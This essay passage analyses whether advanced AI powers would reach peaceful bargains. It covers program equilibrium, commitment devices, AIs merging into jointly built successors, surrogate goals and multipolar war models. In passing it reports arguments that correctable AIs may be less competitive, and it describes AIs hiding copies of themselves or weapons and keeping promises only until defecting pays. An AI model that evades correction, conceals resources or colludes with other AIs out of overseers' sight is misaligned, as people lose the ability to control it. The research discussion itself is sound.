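In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out the simplest case with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. If both share, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, that one gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other does, each programmer gets 1 more by not sharing, so in a single round neither shares and each gets 1.

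Now suppose each programmer submits a program that makes the decision, and each program can read the other's text. Both submit the same program, which shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise keeps. The texts match, so both share and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program keeps its space and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, which makes this a program equilibrium, and the two cooperate even though they play the game only once.

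Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. The programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the two-period example, both sides could submit the same program, which gives the declining side 0.75 in each period if the programs' texts match and fights if they don't. Both sides would do better than by fighting.

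Exact matching is fragile, because one stray space in either text prevents cooperation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a less fragile program. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations cooperates outright, which takes about 20 rounds on average. Every simulation back up the chain then copies that choice. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead designed programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate.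 The two texts can therefore differ, and a program that defects can't exploit them.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved the most general result, which underlies Clifton's claim that the list of causes of conflict is complete. For any two-player game with finitely many options, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Either player can decline to commit and play the original game instead.

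Their theorem also covers prizes that the players can't divide. In one of their games, each side either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If the two sides randomise separately, they can get at most about 3.1 each on average, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. A joint draw to decide which side fights gives them 5 each on average. Kalai and colleagues build the draw into the devices so that neither side can rig it. For example, each side could secretly pick 0 or 1, with A winning if the picks match and B winning if they differ. A side that picks at random guarantees even odds whatever the other does.

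The theorem assumes that each device reads the other correctly and that nobody can swap devices afterwards. Each device must also respond to the other device itself, not to the action that device takes. Kalai and colleagues show why with two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything in real life resembles them.

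### Trading or merging

Reading code is one way to enforce a deal. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested another, which is for AIs to merge as companies do. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or they can merge. Merging avoids some of that work but adds the work of keeping managers and staff loyal to the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their goals together.

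The two AIs might agree on a design for a successor, build it at a site that both can watch, and hand over their resources to it in small instalments before shutting down. Neither has to prove anything about its own mind, because both can inspect the successor as they build it. If one AI stops handing over resources, the other has lost only an instalment. The weak point is anything either AI hides from the start, such as money or a spare copy of itself.

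The economist Robin Hanson suggested that humans could live comfortably on their property among far more capable robots, provided the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that robots that can merge would not need those laws. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it would struggle to merge with one that doesn't. Developers who make their AIs easy to correct may therefore make them worse at cooperating, and so less competitive.

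Skeptics in the 2023 discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compared AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. They also doubted that AIs will have explicit goals that anyone could combine. Dai replied that AIs could negotiate the values of a joint successor without having such goals themselves, and that the nearest human equivalent is perhaps raising children together. This seems right. Merging could then enforce a bargain, but the AIs would first have to agree on how much weight each one's goals get. In the running example, A would hold out for a weight of at least 0.5 and B would concede at most 0.7, so they would still have to settle on a weight in that range.

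### Is that the code it is running?

In Tennenholtz's set-up, a computer receives both programs and runs them. But a rival power could show inspectors one program and run another. Cryptography could help, because a short fingerprint of a file reveals whether anyone has altered it. However, a fingerprint can't show that the machines controlling the missiles run that file, or that no second AI exists in a data centre the inspectors never saw. To check that, inspectors would need access to the hardware. They would also have to trust the cryptography, and unreleased models have recently found weaknesses in it.

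*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that cryptographic commitment devices already coordinate trading between programs with a lot of money at stake. Such a device can hold a digital deposit and forfeit it automatically, much like the deposit that Patell and Guest suggest for states. This works because the money exists only inside the system, unlike a missile, which the device could not seize in the same way.

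Even with the right file, one AI may be unable to predict what another will do. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a small worm and still can't explain most of its behaviour. If advanced AIs are large trained networks, they may be as opaque to one another as people are, or more so, since people evolved together and have adaptations for reading one another. An AI could redesign itself to be easier to read, but it might first have changed something in the outside world, such as by hiding a weapon with standing orders to use it.

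Leskelä also considers mechanisms that don't require the AIs to read each other's minds. They could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator that examines each AI and reports whether that AI intends to keep its promises. The arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the AIs it examines, and could take more resources than the deals are worth. Trust could also pass along a chain. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, A and C can deal through B. This depends on such links existing.

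An AI could bind itself with a simple automatic device, which a rival would find easier to trust than a complex one. The Soviet Union apparently built systems that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. But simple devices can't represent a complicated treaty, and false alarms from causes such as unusual weather have nearly set off nuclear launches. An AI could instead delegate to an agent with different goals, but the rival would then have to verify the agent. Reputation works if the parties expect to meet again, but an AI planning for the very long term could keep every small promise until the stakes were high enough to break one. Leskelä concludes that every approach has serious drawbacks, and expects that some pairs of AIs will be able to trust each other and others won't.

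Clifton warned that the means to start a war may arrive before these abilities do, and an AI that stops to make itself readable may fall behind. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what it is committed to. Clifton also describes an obstacle that might be permanent. A vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations, and the rival might be unable to confirm that the facts it was given to simulate were true.

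### Better promises make better threats

An AI that can bind itself to a treaty may also be able to bind itself to a threat. Suppose A threatens to do 0.3 of damage to B unless B hands over 0.2, and A would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. If A can't bind itself, B ignores the threat, because carrying it out would only make A worse off. If A can bind itself and B is certain of this, B hands over the 0.2 and nothing is destroyed.

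Partial credibility can be worse than either none or perfect credibility. Suppose A can bind itself to a threat but convinces B of this only with probability r. A gains 0.2 if B believes it and loses 0.1 if B doesn't, so A expects to gain from threatening only when r is above one third. At r = 0.5, A makes the threat, and half the time B doesn't believe it and A carries it out, destroying 0.4 in total. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore raises the average loss from zero, when A makes no threats, to 0.2. Clifton warns of cases like this, in which small gains in credibility could lead to greater losses overall, even if perfect credibility would remove the problem.

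Leskelä thinks that AIs will find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. If one AI, B, can verify another AI's commitment only through a burdensome inspection, B will take part when the other AI, A, offers a treaty and refuse when A makes a threat. Similarly, a kidnapper cannot make a threat credible by signing an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But Leskelä makes an exception for crude automatic devices, which are well suited to destructive threats and are also the commitment devices an AI could build earliest.

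### A 50 percent demand against a 70 percent demand

Even perfect enforcement of promises doesn't settle who gets what. Suppose two equally strong AIs, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would suffer losses of 0.3, so war is worth 0.2 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 0.2 to war. But if A locks in a demand for 0.5 and B locks in 0.7, the demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize, so they fight.

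Neither side necessarily reasoned badly. Suppose B expected A to ask for either 30 or 50 percent. B then does better to demand 70 percent than 50 if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that A will ask for only 30. A expected B to demand either 50 or 70 percent. It does better to insist on 50 percent than to settle for 30 as long as it thinks the chance that B will demand 70 is below two thirds. Both can hold these beliefs while agreeing exactly on the odds and costs of war, because they are uncertain only about each other's choice.

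If A had seen B's commitment first, it would have accepted 30 percent, which beats a war value of 0.2. Committing first is therefore an advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo warns that agents who choose actions for their consequences will want to commit as early as possible, sometimes disastrously early. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

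Some remedies limit the damage. Clifton cites a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. Here, A could accept B's offer of 30 percent with a probability just under 60 percent and otherwise fight. B then expects slightly less than 0.5 from its demand, so it gains nothing by demanding too much, and A doesn't have to fight every time. A reader of DiGiovanni's work suggested commitments with graduated penalties. Suppose each side insists on 51 percent, destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, and destroys a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so together they lose 6 percent of the prize but avoid war. This works only if each side can destroy the other's gains in measured amounts.

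### Bargaining without an equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, starts from Tennenholtz's programs but drops the assumption that both players submit them at the same moment. Two AIs bargain in phases separated by T, the first moment when each knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible ones and each does what it said it would, which may mean war.

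Before T, each AI can do three kinds of things. It can commit to limits on its future program, such as never accepting less than half, or hand its decisions to a successor. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Or it can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit. An AI might close its channels because a rival has less to gain from an early, aggressive commitment if the AI will never see it. But the rival may be doing the same, and then neither sees the other's commitment in time.

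The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the usual explanations for war don't apply. It differs from the theorem of Kalai and colleagues in not assuming that the AIs reach an equilibrium. The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that anyone will reach one.

In a follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni asks why AIs with such powers wouldn't avoid clashing. B could wait to see A's program before choosing its own, but A's program might demand more from any AI that looks first, since such an AI is probably willing to adjust. B could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A's program might demand more from programs of that sort. So B may prefer to commit without looking at A's program and accept some risk of war.

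The AIs might also expect to think alike, so that each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni argues that two AIs with the same decision theory can still describe the problem differently or start from different evidence. A rival's record wouldn't settle the matter either, because its past bargains probably had lower stakes and its views may have changed. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that clashes are inevitable, or even that risking one is rational. The argument shows that binding promises and full information don't guarantee a deal, but it gives little indication of how often AIs would fail to reach one. Two AIs trained in similar ways might both find an even split so obvious that they rarely clash.

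### Making a clash less costly

AIs that can't be sure of reaching a deal could agree in advance to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining turns out. In one version, the AIs make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. They don't have to agree on what would be fair. In the example above, each expects 0.5 from a simulated war between equals, compared with 0.2 from a real one.

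However, making failed bargaining less harmful encourages each AI to demand more. If a clash leads to a real war, B should demand 70 percent only if it is fairly sure that A will give way. If a clash leads to a simulated war worth 0.5, B loses nothing by demanding 70 percent, and A can reason the same way. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes a condition called participation independence, under which each AI makes the same demand that it would have made if the other had refused to take part. For this to reassure B, B must be able to check what A would have demanded if B had refused, which is harder than checking what A is doing now.

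The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists further reasons why an agent might refuse. It may want to look aggressive, or the parties may want different safe Pareto improvements, which brings back the problem of incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct programs that overcome these obstacles under certain assumptions. Their programs leave no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. This guarantee helps when war would be worse than surrender. If war reduced the payoff of each of the two equal AIs by 0.6 instead of 0.3, each would expect −0.1 from fighting and 0 from total surrender. With a reduction of 0.3, the guarantee adds nothing because war is better than surrender.

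The 2024 result assumes that the agents commit independently of one another and that none expects to be punished for taking part. In a research agenda, DiGiovanni hopes to relax both assumptions and acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

Surrogate goals are meant to make threats against an AI harmless when they are carried out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Developers give an AI an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing computer simulations of clouds. The AI cares about this goal slightly more than about the things it is meant to protect, so an extortionist's best threat is to simulate clouds. The AI gives in as often as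 it would have before, so the extortionist is no worse off. If the AI refuses, the extortionist simulates clouds, which hurts nobody.

It also matters how much the extortionist loses by carrying out the substitute threat. In the earlier example, threatening was worthwhile only if A had more than a one in three chance of convincing B, because A lost 0.1 when it had to act. If A loses only 0.01 by simulating clouds, threatening becomes worthwhile at a chance of about 5 percent, so B will face many more threats and sometimes give in. The extortionist should therefore lose about as much by carrying out the substitute threat as by carrying out the original. Extortionists must also be able to verify the new goal, or they will go on threatening the old one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, have begun trying to build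 such goals into agents based on language models.

Surrogate goals might work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. DiGiovanni imagines developers adopting a seemingly prudent rule that forbids their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, since a hasty early commitment could rule them out.

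### Limits on fighting

When war starts, the two sides may still want to limit it. To do so, they need rules that each can expect the other to recognise, usually without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement focal points. He noted that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. States have observed similar limits on crossing borders, attacking cities and civilians, and mistreating prisoners.

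Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war* that humans and AIs may lack focal points of this kind. The limits that states observe in war work partly because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so a rule against bombing cities would protect only one side. Even if both sides wanted to avoid total war, they might not find a limit that both recognised. Goldstein counts this as a commitment problem, but it seems closer to miscoordination, because perfect enforcement wouldn't help two sides that couldn't agree on a rule.

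Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for instance by giving AIs their own territory. An AI that could copy itself elsewhere would have less to lose there than people have in their cities. Data centres are a closer match to cities, but an AI would also use them to design weapons and direct its forces, so promising to spare them would be more like promising to spare the enemy's arms factories.

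## Peace among more than two powers

When two powers bargain, a settlement only has to give each more than war would. Among three powers, any two may do better by joining forces against the other, and a deal that satisfies two may give the third a reason to attack. Neither problem arises in Fearon's model, which has only two sides, so the optimists need a further argument that a world with many AI powers could avoid war.

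### A prize that any two can take

Suppose A, B and C dispute a prize worth 1. Any two can defeat the third for certain and then split the prize, but fighting destroys 0.1 of it. If all three share equally, each gets about 0.33, but A and B could get 0.45 each by attacking C. C could prevent this by offering B 0.5, keeping 0.3 and leaving A with 0.2. But A could then offer C 0.4 to join it in attacking B, which would leave A with 0.5.

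A division is safe only if each pair's shares add up to at least 1 − c, so the totals for the three pairs must sum to at least 3 − 3c. That sum is always 2, because each power belongs to two pairs and its share is counted twice. A safe division therefore requires 2 ≥ 3 − 3c, which means c must be at least one third. In the running two-power example, war cost 0.2 in total and left plenty of room for a deal, but the same cost would leave three powers with no safe division.

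Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, found that peace can fail even when a society's groups know everything about one another and can make binding payments. In one version of the model, a group that makes up a tenth of the population expects about 16% of society's wealth from fighting the rest. Its members fight hard because they would share the winnings among few people. Society can afford to pay one such group to stay at peace, but paying all ten would take more than one and a half times its total wealth.

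With more powers, the losses from war must be even larger to prevent an attack. If any 11 of 20 equal powers can defeat the other nine, an equal split gives those 11 a combined 0.55 of the total, so their losses from fighting must be at least 0.45. If strong defences mean that attackers need 15 of the 20, losses of 0.25 are enough.

These results assume that the larger side always wins. If two of three equal powers attacked the third together and had only a two-thirds chance of winning, they would expect 0.67 − c. An equal split already gives them 0.67, so it would be safe however small the cost of war. Using different assumptions, Krainin (2014) showed in *Multilateral War Bargaining* that three fully informed players who bargain once always avoid war.

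The three powers could also sign a pact to defend whichever of them is attacked. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, each has a two in three chance of being in the winning pair, so it expects 0.3 from a scramble to form a pair. All three would sign because an equal split gives each of them 0.33. But once A and B are negotiating, each can get 0.45, so the pact works only if it binds all three before any pair forms.

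Repeated dealings can partly replace the pact. Suppose a new prize appears every year, and a pair that seizes one year's prize sets off a scramble in every later year. Each member of the pair gains 0.12 at once and loses 0.03 a year afterwards. If the powers value next year at least 78 percent as much as this year, they gain nothing overall by attacking. However, this works only if the victim survives to take part in later years, because A and B have no later scramble to fear if they can remove C for good.

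Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, modelled any number of fully informed countries whose strength varies over time, partly by chance. In their model, war is inevitable and spreads quickly if the countries are patient enough. Less patient countries can keep the peace more easily when they are equally strong or when something preserves the existing inequalities in strength. An AI that planned for centuries would be closer to the patient countries.

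### Partners who may turn on each other

A and B also have to trust each other, because the stronger may attack the weaker once C is gone. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) starts from an earlier model of ruling juntas in which the side with more total strength always wins. In that model, a junta whose members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3 is stable, because any winning attack would need the help of a member who would then be the next victim. If the strongest member helps to remove any of the others, nobody can stop it from removing the rest. If the other three remove the strongest, the member with 11 can then remove the 7 and the 3.

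Most of this protection disappears when Polborn and Polborn add chance to the fighting. In their model, a side with strength a beats one with strength d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), so a larger α makes the stronger side more likely to win. Suppose three powers have strengths of 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27, which are also their shares in peace, and α is 2. If the two weaker powers attack the strongest, they win with probability 0.69. The middle power then attacks its partner and wins with probability 0.6. Even if the weakest power foresees this, it expects a share of 0.28 from joining the attack, slightly more than its share in peace.

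If α is 4, the weakest power expects only 0.26 from such an attack and would refuse to join. But the middle power can attack the strongest without asking. The weakest then expects 0.22 if it stays out, because it would probably have to face the strongest alone later. It therefore joins, and the middle power's prospects rise from 0.33 to 0.58. Polborn and Polborn mention an interpretation of the First World War in which Serbia and Austria started the fighting to draw in Russia and Germany, which would not have started it themselves.

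In their model, a stable division among three players is fairly rare and requires large differences in strength. The model probably overstates the danger for powers that can make deals, because its players can't pay one another to keep the peace, and they lose nothing by fighting unless they are defeated.

Distrust between two powers can protect a third, because each may fear that the other will turn on it once the third is defeated. Two AIs that could bind themselves to a fair split, or merge into a joint successor, would have little reason for that fear. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make international systems less stable. The optimists' hope that AIs will keep their promises is therefore much more reassuring for a world of two powers than for a world of three.

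### What a third power can prevent

A third power may also protect a victim. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, summarizes Wagner's argument that if A attacks B, C has to help B, because C could not hold out against A if A seized all of B's resources. The weaker powers also have reason to combine against the strongest. Suppose three powers have 9, 6 and 3 points. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the middle one, it ends up with about 5 points against a rival with 13. If it helps the middle one defeat the strongest, it ends up with 6 against 12.

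Ruggiero (2023) used data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 and found that countries tend to join the stronger side rather than the weaker one. Economic ties also kept some countries out of wars they might otherwise have joined, which made the wars smaller but led to more attacks, since attackers had less to fear from outsiders.

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows how a third state can either cause a war or prevent one. Suppose three equally strong states disagree about a policy that will apply to all of them, such as a limit on military AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, state 1 wants 0, state 2 wants 0.5 and state 3 wants 1. The winner of any war sets the policy, and war would cost the three states 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. A war between states 1 and 2 would lead to an average policy of 0.25, so state 1 would rather attack state 2 than accept a policy above 0.375.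 A war between states 1 and 3 would lead to an average policy of 0.5, so state 3 would rather attack state 1 than accept a policy below 0.4. No policy prevents both attacks, even though all three states know all the facts and would keep any agreement.

Deterrence solves the problem here. If states 1 and 2 fought, state 3 would join, moving the average result to 0.5. State 1 would therefore accept any policy up to 0.625. State 3 is likewise deterred from attacking state 2 because state 1 would join that war. Every policy between 0.4 and 0.625 would therefore hold. But deterrence can fail. If state 2 wanted a policy of 0.1 and were three times as strong as each of the others, and state 1's cost of war were 0.1, state 1 would accept no more than 0.36 and all three could end up fighting. In Gallop's simulations, about 1 percent of nearly 6.9 million combinations of strengths, costs and aims led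 to war.

Gallop finds that three states can always divide a good peacefully, while Ray considers divisible wealth the more dangerous stake. They differ mainly because small groups in Ray's model fight harder than their size suggests, whereas a state's chances of winning in Gallop's model are proportional to its strength.

Private information can also spread a war. According to *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, a state with an enemy on each side may end up fighting both even if only one enemy has private information. The other enemy may join the war before the central state wins and grows stronger, or the central state may attack that enemy early to gain an advantage.

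Alliances alone don't secure peace. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, prove that without trade no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable. Alliances take resources to maintain, so countries drop the ones they don't need, and the remaining network is vulnerable to a successful attack. Between 1816 and 1950, a country had about 2.5 alliances on average, and nearly a third of alliances ended within five years. From 1951 to 2003, the average was 10.5, and only about 5 percent ended within five years. Jackson and Nei attribute much of the change to trade.

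### Are two powers safer than many?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether the number of great powers affects the risk of war. Kenneth Waltz thought two was the safest number, because each power knows who its rival is, watches it closely and relies on its own strength more than on allies. John Mearsheimer agreed, and thought the most dangerous world was one with several great powers, one of them much stronger than the others. But Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that peace is more likely with more powers, partly because each can give less attention to any one quarrel.

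Motin thinks three is the worst number of powers for peace. Three powers watch one another as tensely as two do, but each has few possible allies, and an alliance between any two threatens the third's existence. Motin's evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from China in the third and sixth centuries AD. In these cases, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, and when one power declined suddenly, the others raced to seize what it had. These three cases are weak evidence about how nuclear powers would behave.

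Modern evidence doesn't settle the dispute either. Levy (2002) reports in *War and Peace* that the twentieth century had only three great-power wars, arguably none of them after the Second World War. That peace has spanned the Cold War between two superpowers, a period when one power dominated, and the later rise of others. Nuclear weapons were present throughout, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the number of powers. Krainin and Wiseman found no consistent effect of the number of countries in their model.

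Gallop reports that 2 percent of military disputes between two states became wars, compared with 15 percent of those among more than two. Extra parties may make settlement harder, as they do in Gallop's model, but serious disputes also attract more parties, so the difference probably overstates the effect of adding a party.

### How small risks add up

A world with many powers may not be peaceful even if each pair is very unlikely to fight. If each of n pairs has a yearly probability q of war, and the pairs are independent, the chance of a year without war is (1 − q)^n. Three powers form 3 pairs, but 20 powers form 190. If q is 1 percent, the chance of a peaceful year is 97 percent with three powers and 15 percent with 20.

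Actual rates of war are much lower. Jackson and Nei calculate that each pair of countries averaged 0.00056 wars a year from 1820 to 1959 and 0.00005 from 1960 to 2000. The table shows what such rates would mean over a century.

| Yearly chance of war per pair | Chance of no war in a century, 3 actors | Chance of no war in a century, 20 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.00056 | 85% | 0.002% |
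| 0.00005 | 98.5% | 39% |

For 20 actors to have a 90 percent chance of a century without war, the yearly risk of war between each pair could be no higher than about 1 in 180,000, compared with 1 in 2,800 for three actors.

The historical rates probably make peace among AI powers look too easy, because most pairs of countries are far apart and have nothing to fight over. Jackson and Nei also give the rate per country, which was 0.004 wars a year from 1960 to 2000. If 20 actors each fought at that rate, always one against one, there would be a war every 25 years on average and about a 2 percent chance of a century without war.

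The assumption of independence could be wrong in two ways. If Deutsch and Singer were right, each pair's risk would fall as the number of actors grew. A shared cause, such as a new weapon that favours whoever strikes first, could also raise the risk for every pair at once. Wars would then come in clusters, with longer periods of peace between them but more powers fighting when war broke out.

### Would a peace enforced by a joint AI still be multipolar?

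One way to stop the risks from adding up is to enforce a treaty among all the powers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a world with many powers could later become a singleton this way. All the powers would gain from ending wars and arms races, but today it is hard to check that everyone complies and to punish those who don't. Advanced AI might make both much easier, for example if the parties jointly built a superintelligence whose only task was to enforce the treaty. If no party could defy this superintelligence, it would prevent any challenge to itself, as a singleton does, even if it did nothing but stop wars.

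Some scenario writers nevertheless describe such outcomes as multipolar. In one scenario, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data centre complex, inspect it together and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. In another, rival states deter one another from racing ahead by threatening sabotage, until they agree on a treaty that AIs enforce. The AIs prevent any nation from taking over a large part of the others, and each state can verify that the AIs comply. No nation dominates in either scenario, but the first is much closer to a singleton because every government depends on the same system.

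A limited enforcer could leave the powers independent. If each power in the three-power example has a strength of 1, two attackers have a combined strength of 2, so their victim needs an enforcer with a strength of at least 1. An enforcer of that minimum strength is no stronger than any one of the powers, and all three together could shut it down. They could also require unanimity to end the treaty, so that two powers planning to attack the third could not end it without the third's consent.

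The enforcer is harder to keep weak when there are more powers. With 20 equal powers, a victim might face 19 attackers, and the enforcer would need to be as strong as 18 powers to match them. Only nearly all the powers acting together could remove an enforcer that strong. If bystanders reliably helped the victim, the enforcer could be much weaker. Nine powers facing 11, for example, would need an enforcer only as strong as two powers.

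The enforcer must also keep up with the powers it restrains. If one of the three secretly doubled its strength, it and one partner could defeat the victim and the enforcer together. The treaty would therefore have to cover AI development as well as armies. An enforcer that decides how strong each member may become has much more authority than one that only repels invasions, which supports Bostrom's argument. The members might still keep their own laws, aims and wealth. The world would be multipolar in that no power could dictate to the others, but it would have something like a singleton on the question of war.

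Any two powers could also build an enforcer of their own, which would make their alliance permanent and leave the third exposed. *Trilateral Politics in Hierarchy, War, and State Formation* models how a third party's threat of war affects whether two others unite politically. A power that saw two rivals about to merge their AIs might attack before they finished, just as a declining power might attack a rival before it grows stronger. To avoid this, the two would have to let the third join on acceptable terms, or at least convince it that the merged AI would leave it alone.

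## Whether trade has kept states from fighting

Trade might help keep the peace even without an enforcer to threaten attackers, because countries that trade with each other lose more by fighting. Montesquieu thought so in the eighteenth century. A few years before the First World War, Norman Angell similarly argued that the great powers had become too entangled economically to profit from fighting one another. Researchers have tested the idea on trade and conflict records going back to 1870, and they still disagree about some of the results.

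### Why trade might prevent a war

The simplest mechanism is that war interrupts trade. Suppose A and B in the running example also have trade worth 0.05 to each, which a war would end. A then expects 0.45 from war instead of 0.5, and B would concede up to 0.75 instead of 0.7, so the bargaining range widens from 0.2 to 0.3. Only losses that a country can't make good elsewhere count, so if it could buy the same goods from someone else at a slightly higher price, it would lose only the difference.

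Open financial markets might also help by showing rivals how determined a country is. Suppose one country values an island at $10 billion, while another that is bluffing values it at $2 billion. If threatening war scares off investors and costs $5 billion, only the first country would make the threat, so its rival learns that it isn't bluffing. A country closed to foreign investors can threaten for free, so its rivals learn little from its threats. Gartzke emphasizes this mechanism in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007).

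Trade can also make conquest less worthwhile. A country that can buy oil has less reason to seize an oil field, and much of a modern economy's wealth lies in skilled people who may flee an invader or refuse to work for one. If A could use only half of what it conquered, the value of war to A would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

Finally, exporters and banks with foreign loans may lobby for peace. This matters most when a leader doesn't bear the costs of war personally. In the earlier example of a leader who wanted glory, war was worth 0.72 to the leader and B would concede only 0.7. If the leader would lose exporters' support by going to war, and that support was worth 0.05, war would be worth 0.67 and a deal would again be possible. But arms makers and firms that compete with imports also lobby, and they may gain from hostility.

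### Hidden costs and rising rivals

Even with a wider range of deals, states can still fight when both would prefer some deal to war. In the earlier example, where B's cost of war was hidden, A gambled on demanding the whole prize if it saw more than a 40 percent chance that B's cost was high. With trade worth 0.05 to each side, A can safely demand 0.75 and loses more if B fights, so it gambles only if it puts that chance above about 55 percent. Trade therefore prevents a war if A puts the chance at 50 percent, but not if A puts it at 60.

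Trade helps even less when power is shifting. In the two-period example, the declining side expected 1.4 from attacking and 1.1 from peace. Trade worth 0.05 to it in each period raises the value of peace only to 1.15, because tomorrow the stronger side can demand more of the prize and cancel out that period's gain from trade. Trade would have to be worth at least 0.2 in each period to prevent the attack.

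The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether trade prevents war depends on how much trade leaders expect in the future. Suppose trade is worth 0.25 to the declining side in each period. Peace is worth 1.5 to that side if it expects trade to continue, but only 1.35 if it expects its rival to end trade tomorrow. War is worth 1.4, so the declining side attacks in the second case, even though the two countries trade the same amount today in both cases.

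Copeland's 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, examines 40 episodes involving major powers. Japan in 1941 fits his theory well. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and cut it off that summer, and Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel. The theory is harder to apply to cases without an embargo, because historians must infer what leaders expected from records that often support more than one reading.

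Trade can also cause a power shift. The article *Microchips and sneakers* reports evidence that trade can do less to reduce conflict as the weaker state gets better at exploiting what it gains. Selling a rival sneakers makes it richer, but selling it microchips may also improve its weapons.

### Counting disputes

In most statistical studies, each observation is a pair of countries in a given year, and the outcome is whether the pair had a militarized dispute. In these disputes, one government openly threatens, displays or uses force against the other, but very few of them are wars.

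Oneal and Russett's *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) found that both trade and democracy made disputes between states less likely during the Cold War decades. The study covered 827 pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, with 20,990 yearly observations in all. It measured trade as a share of national income and used the figure for whichever country in the pair depended on trade less.

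Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, reanalysed Oneal and Russett's data, taking account of how long each pair of states had been at peace. A pair that has a dispute this year is much more likely to have one next year, and Oneal and Russett had counted each year of a continuing dispute as a new one. In the reanalysis, the estimated effect of trade fell to a fifth of its former size and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of democracy hardly changed. Trade still seemed to shorten disputes, but not to prevent them from starting.

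Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, objected that holding the length of peace fixed gives trade too little credit. If trade helps to keep two countries at peace, a long peace is partly a result of trade. Holding its length fixed is a little like testing whether exercise prevents heart disease while holding blood pressure fixed. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that trade caused the peace.

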